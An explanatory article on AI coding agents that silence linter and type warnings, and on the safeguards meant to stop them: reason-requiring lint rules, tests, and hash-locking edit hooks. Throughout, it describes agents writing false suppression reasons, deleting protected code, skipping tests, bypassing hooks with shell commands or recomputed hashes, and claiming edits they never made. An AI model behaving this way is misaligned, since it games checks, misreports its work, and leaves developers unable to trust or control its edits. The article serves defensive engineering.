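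Sometimes a warning is valid but fixing the underlying problem isn't part of the task. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) added type checking to two private JavaScript codebases totalling 81,000 lines. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was meant to leave the programs' behaviour unchanged. When an agent couldn't resolve an error without changing that behaviour, it inserted an `@ts-expect-error` comment. The comment marked the error for a person to review if it revealed a bug, or gave a neutral explanation if the code was valid but TypeScript couldn't express it.

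AgenticTyper also protected against the deletion shortcut. After every edit, a hook converted the file to plain JavaScript, compared it with the original, and alerted the agent if any executable code had changed. Deleting an awkward call would have triggered an alert, but adding a comment or a type annotation would not.

The two codebases started with 633 type errors. AgenticTyper cleared all of them in each of three runs, taking an average of 20 minutes and about $25, but it left an average of 409 suppressions. Pohle classes 383 of these as necessary and 26 as avoidable. Some of the avoidable ones appeared because an agent suppressed the same bug everywhere it caused an error instead of once at its source. The paper doesn't report how many of the suppressions marked bugs and how many marked valid code.

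### What separates use from misuse

A suppression that silences a false warning can look the same as one that hides a real bug. They differ in what the agent found out before adding the suppression and what it tells people afterwards.

A legitimate suppression starts with a judgement that the warning is false, that the code is deliberate, or that the repair is outside the task. Two failed attempts at a repair don't justify any of those judgements. In the shop example, the error is real and the user asked for a fix. An agent that finds the documented default has no reason to suppress the error. If there were no documented default, it could reasonably leave the choice to the owner.

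The suppression should also hide as little as possible, and the available markers force some compromises:

| System | Marker it normally adds | What the marker hides |
|---|---|---|
| CodeCureAgent | `//NOSONAR` | Every SonarQube warning on the line |
| NullRepair | `castToNonnull(...)` | The possible null in one expression |
| AgenticTyper | `@ts-expect-error` | Every type error on the next line |

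SonarQube also accepts `@SuppressWarnings` naming a single rule. Joos and colleagues told CodeCureAgent to prefer the one-line comment, because the annotation covers a whole declaration and could hide the same problem in code added later. Of the three markers in the table, only `@ts-expect-error` is self-checking.

The reason has to be true, which is harder to guarantee than its presence. One of CodeCureAgent's suppressions reads `//NOSONAR Intentional param inversion`. The agent had looked up every use of the two methods involved and confirmed that one was meant to reverse the other's arguments. By contrast, suppose an agent wrote this in the shop's code:

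```ts
// @ts-expect-error: cancelAfter always contains a number
scheduleCancel(order, settings.get("cancelAfter"));
```

The comment is narrow, explained and easy to find, but it's false, because the owner may never have set a value. If the agent had to leave the default to the owner, an honest comment would be:

```ts
// @ts-expect-error: BUG, cancels at once if cancelAfter is missing; default undecided
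scheduleCancel(order, settings.get("cancelAfter"));
```

This version leaves the bug in place, but a reviewer can see what is wrong and what decision is needed to fix it. But the comment may be one of hundreds, so the agent should also mention the suppression in its final message. "All 633 type errors resolved" would be a poor summary of AgenticTyper's work without a mention of the 409 suppressions. For the shop, the agent could write, "The type check passes, but I suppressed one real error because the default cancellation time is undecided."

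## How can deliberate code be protected when an annotation is not enough?

Even an honest, well-explained annotation does nothing when an agent deletes it. Other protections react to a wrong edit, some more forcefully than others:

| Protection | Response to a wrong edit | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | None | Somebody has to write it and keep it true | The agent deletes it along with the code |
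| Compiler-checked attribute | A warning | Exists only for a few patterns and needs the right compiler options | The agent clears the warning the wrong way, for instance with a `break` |
| Test of the unusual behaviour | A failing test | Somebody has to write the test and run it | The agent changes or skips the test |
| Required human review | A delay | A reviewer's time on every change to the file | The reviewer misses one deleted line in a large change |
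| Hook that refuses the edit | A block | Setup for each harness, and some refusals of good edits | The agent changes the file in a way the hook doesn't cover |

A test sometimes protects deliberate code better than a hook, even though a hook can block an edit outright. The test can detect lost behaviour whichever file the agent changed, while the hook stops only the edits its author anticipated. The evidence on these options consists of documentation, one practitioner's account and two related experiments, none of which is a direct test of intent annotations.

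Review is also an imprecise safeguard. On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file can list people who have to approve changes to particular files, but it can't single out one import. The owner is asked to review every change to the file and still has to notice if the import has been deleted.

### Four versions of the Pillow import

Suppose the import is in `viewer.py`, which also has a `load` function that opens a picture. The first version of the import line has only `# noqa: F401`, and the second adds the reason, `# registers the .spam handler`. Ruff reports nothing if an agent deletes the import in either version, so the reason can only help before the edit.

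The third version keeps the marked import and adds a test:

```python
from viewer import load

def test_formats():
    assert load("tests/hopper.spam").format == "SPAM"
```

Deleting the import now makes `test_formats` fail with Pillow's "cannot identify image file" error. The message doesn't mention the import, but an agent that has just deleted it should be able to work out the cause.

`test_formats` can pass even without the import in `viewer.py`. Pillow keeps one list of formats for the whole running program, so if any other test file imports `SpamImagePlugin` directly, the handler is registered for every test in that run. Running `test_formats` in a separate process avoids this.

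For the fourth version, the developers move the plugin's two registration calls into a function, much as pillow-heif does with `register_heif_opener()`:

```python
import SpamImagePlugin

SpamImagePlugin.register()
```

The import no longer looks unused, so it needs no marker.

| Version | Wrong edit | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | Delete the line | Nothing |
| Marker with a reason | Delete the line | Nothing |
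| Marker and test | Delete the line | `test_formats` fails |
| `register()` call | Delete only the import | Ruff reports an undefined name, and the program crashes with a `NameError` |
| `register()` call | Delete only the call | Ruff reports an unused import |
| `register()` call | Delete both | Nothing |

The `register()` version doesn't catch every mistake. If an agent deletes the call, Ruff's warning gives it a reason to delete the import too. But an agent has much less reason to touch either line, because a call named `register` looks like ordinary working code. This version also still works if the import is changed to a `lazy import`, since the call makes Python load the plugin.

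This version requires changing the plugin, so only teams that can edit the plugin can use it. Any other program that relied on the import alone stops opening `.spam` files until somebody adds the call there. The test is still worth keeping because it covers the case where both lines disappear.

### Linter rules that require a reason

Some linters check suppression comments. In its recommended configuration, typescript-eslint's `ban-ts-comment` rule rejects `@ts-ignore` and accepts `@ts-expect-error` only with a description of at least three characters, so "TODO" passes. The strict configuration raises the minimum to ten characters. A project can also require the description to match a pattern, such as an error number followed by "because" and an explanation.

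The Go linter *nolintlint* began as a separate tool that required an explanation for every `//nolint` comment by default. In golangci-lint, that requirement is off by default. If a project turns it on, the linter checks that each explanation has "nonzero length". This version also reports `//nolint` comments that have no effect, unless the project allows them.

Clippy has an optional rule, `allow_attributes_without_reason`, that requires a reason for both plain and self-checking suppressions in Rust. According to Clippy's source code, the rule only checks for a field named `reason` and ignores its text, so `reason = ""` passes.

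thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* is specifically meant to stop agents from silencing checks, which it describes as frequent without giving any counts. Every suppression needs a matching entry at the top of the file:

```python
"""
Suppressions:
    - F401: importing SpamImagePlugin registers the .spam handler
"""
```

In the Pillow example, keeping the reason in the file header can give an agent a second chance to read it. If the agent deletes the import and its marker but leaves the header alone, thailint reports an orphaned entry. This works only if the file has no other F401 suppression, because thailint matches entries by rule, not by line. Matching by rule also lets an agent add `# noqa: F401` to a second import without writing a new explanation.

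thailint's error message also says that a suppression needs human approval. The linter can't verify that anybody approved it, so an agent that simply adds the entry gets a clean result.

These rules all check that a reason is present, but not whether it is true. The false comment in the online shop, "cancelAfter always contains a number", would satisfy both typescript-eslint's default rule and its strict one. The error messages may even encourage agents to invent reasons. Clippy suggests adding `reason = ".."`, and thailint prints a template containing "[Your justification here]". An agent trying to get a clean run can fill in either one with something plausible without investigating. The written reason still gives a reviewer a claim to check.

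Having to give a reason for every suppression can also become a chore. In a mailing-list discussion about Rust code in the Linux kernel, Miguel (2025) supported reasons for non-obvious cases but doubted that enforcing them "for every single case" was worthwhile. If programmers have to explain obvious suppressions, many will probably write filler that agents will later read.

The same kind of rule can protect tests. If `test_formats` fails, an agent could skip it, and thailint and Clippy can both report tests skipped without a stated reason. However, thailint's default configuration excludes the `tests/` directory, where most projects keep their tests.

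### Locking a region with a hash

A hook can refuse an edit before it happens. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code hooks shows how to protect files such as `.env`:

1. The model requests an edit.
2. Claude Code runs the hook and passes it the file path and the proposed change.
3. The hook finds the path on a list of protected files, prints a reason and exits with code 2.
4. Claude Code cancels the edit and returns the reason to the model.

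Phoenix, in *Edit-Locking Hand-Crafted Logic with Agent Hooks*, extends this to individual functions. This is one practitioner's method, published without measurements. In Phoenix's format, the timeout from the earlier example would look like this, with a made-up hash:

```python
# @locked hash=9b41e7 reason="load balancer drops idle connections after 60 s"
TIMEOUT = 37
# @end-locked
```

The hash is a short string calculated from the exact text between the two markers. If anyone changes even a space in that text, the recalculated hash no longer matches the stored one. Phoenix checks the hashes in a hook and again in continuous integration (CI), where a server tests each proposed change. To change locked code, a developer updates the code and then the hash, in a commit labelled `unlock:`.

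The published Claude Code hook lets the first bad edit through. It runs before the edit, but the script that checks the hashes receives only the file's path, so it hashes the old text, which still matches. After that, the hook blocks every further edit to the file, including one that would undo the damage. A working version would apply the proposed edit to a copy and hash the result. Phoenix's simpler lock for whole files doesn't have this problem, because it only looks for a marker in the file.

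Other failures are easy to overlook:

- **Shell commands.** Anthropic warns that a hook set to run on the editing tools doesn't see changes that the agent makes with a shell command such as `sed`. The guide suggests a further hook that scans the files at the end of each turn.
- **Crashes.** Phoenix's script depends on a program called `jq`. If `jq` is missing, the script exits with a code other than 2, and Claude Code allows the edit. Setting the hook's `onFailure` option to `"block"` prevents this.
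- **Changes to the lock.** The agent can recalculate the hash or delete both markers, and the CI check as described will pass. A list of locked regions in a separate, reviewed file would catch this.
- **Changes elsewhere.** The hash covers only the text between the markers. Other code could overwrite `TIMEOUT` while the locked line stays the same.

Agentic Software Engineering points out that each coding agent needs its own implementation of the same hooks, so a team that uses several agents has more to maintain. The differences between products also change quickly. Phoenix describes Cursor as able to react only after an edit, but a reply in a forum thread about mid-2026 versions, *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, confirms that Cursor runs hooks before its file-writing tool and that these hooks have a bug.

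### How agents react to a refusal

In a related experiment, *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested a hook that stops agents from declaring outdated library versions and tells them which version to use instead. The experiment ran 60 tasks three times each with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode. With the hook on, Opus first wrote an outdated version in 42 runs and ended with the latest one in 39 of them. DeepSeek first wrote an outdated version in 54 runs and ended with the latest one in 52.

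These success rates may not apply to locked code, because those agents had an easy way to comply. A hook protecting `TIMEOUT = 37` can't provide a replacement value.

In 11 runs, DeepSeek's output described the hook's message as a suspected prompt injection, meaning text planted to take control of the agent. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to the harnesses. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its system prompt includes an instruction to treat such feedback as the user's. OpenCode returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying the source. A refusal message should therefore identify the hook and the project rule it enforces.

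The hook also rejected some deliberate choices. Both models pinned an old release of a Go package because newer releases needed a later version of Go than the machine had. A run counted as successful if the agent switched from its old version to the latest one, even if it had a good reason for choosing the old one. In one of the three Opus failures, the agent kept an old version for compatibility.

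### Turning written rules into checks

ContextCov automates the step from a written rule to an enforced one. As Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, explains (this is a different Sharma), the system splits an instruction file into separate rules and uses language models to write a check for each. There are four kinds of check:

- A ban on a command becomes a small program that intercepts the command before it runs.
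- A coding convention becomes a search of the code's syntax tree.
- A rule about which modules may import which becomes a check on a graph of the imports.
- A rule that needs judgement goes to a language model, which can warn but not block.

ContextCov reads instruction files and ignores comments in source code, so the `# noqa` on the Pillow import wouldn't lead it to protect that import. Someone would have to add a rule such as "`viewer.py` must import `SpamImagePlugin`" to AGENTS.md. A check for that rule could then report the deletion.

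The evaluation ran GPT-5.2 in OpenCode on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. In one condition, the agent received only the instruction file. In the other two, it also got up to five rounds of feedback, from ContextCov's checks in one and from Claude Opus 4.5 acting as a critic in the other.

| Condition | Final patches with no violations | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
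| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Critic's feedback | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's feedback | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The gain in compliance is partly built in, because the scoring used the same ContextCov checks that the agent had spent up to five rounds satisfying. The critic's 50.3% is also doubtful. The paper reports the same count, 151 clean patches out of 300, and the same average of 1.01 violations whether the checks or the critic assessed those patches. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

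The share of issues resolved is a better measure, because the benchmark's tests determine it. Agents resolved 13 more issues with ContextCov than with the instruction file alone (*p* = 0.031) and 15 more than with the critic (*p* = 0.046). The paper made three comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and neither result would pass the usual corrected threshold of 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017. The results suggest that enforcing the rules did no overall harm, but they're weak evidence that it helped agents fix bugs.

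Wrong checks are a bigger concern. When people examined 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in existing code, they found that only 82.8% were real. The system also interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. The number of Pylint tasks resolved fell from three of six to none. Pylint had the most checks, at 135, but six tasks are too few to establish that the checks caused the drop. A language model compiled the instruction files from each project's documentation and settings, so they may not match what the maintainers would have written.

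### Locks and legitimate maintenance

Heavy locking would preserve a lot of code that ought to change. A hook that protected every marker would also protect the stale ones, and it would block the removal of the Pillow import even after a user had asked to drop `.spam` support.

Phoenix recommends locking only "the five functions you actually trust". According to the post, if half the repository is locked, agents start claiming to have made changes that they didn't make. This is an opinion based on experience, without supporting data. An agent could also evade a lock without lying, for example by writing a second pricing function and calling it instead of the locked one.

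Tests block fewer useful changes than hash locks do because they check behaviour rather than text. Suppose an agent replaces the marked import with the explicit `register()` call and updates the plugin to match. `.spam` files still open, so `test_formats` passes, but a hash lock on the old import would block the improvement. Where behaviour is hard to test, a narrower automatic comparison may still be possible, such as AgenticTyper's check for changed executable code or Wynter's check for deleted files.

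Locks suit generated files better, since nobody should edit those by hand. The refusal message can include the source file to change and the command that regenerates the file. If the agent runs the generator as a shell command, a hook that covers only the editing tools won't block it.

For code that should rarely change, a hook can require the user's approval instead of blocking the edit outright. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before an edit can return `"ask"`, which shows the user a permission prompt. The user can approve deleting the `.spam` code if they asked to drop `.spam` support, or reject the deletion if they only wanted tidier imports. When Claude Code runs without an interactive user, the hook can return `"defer"`, which ends the turn and saves the requested edit so that the program controlling the agent can get an answer and resume.
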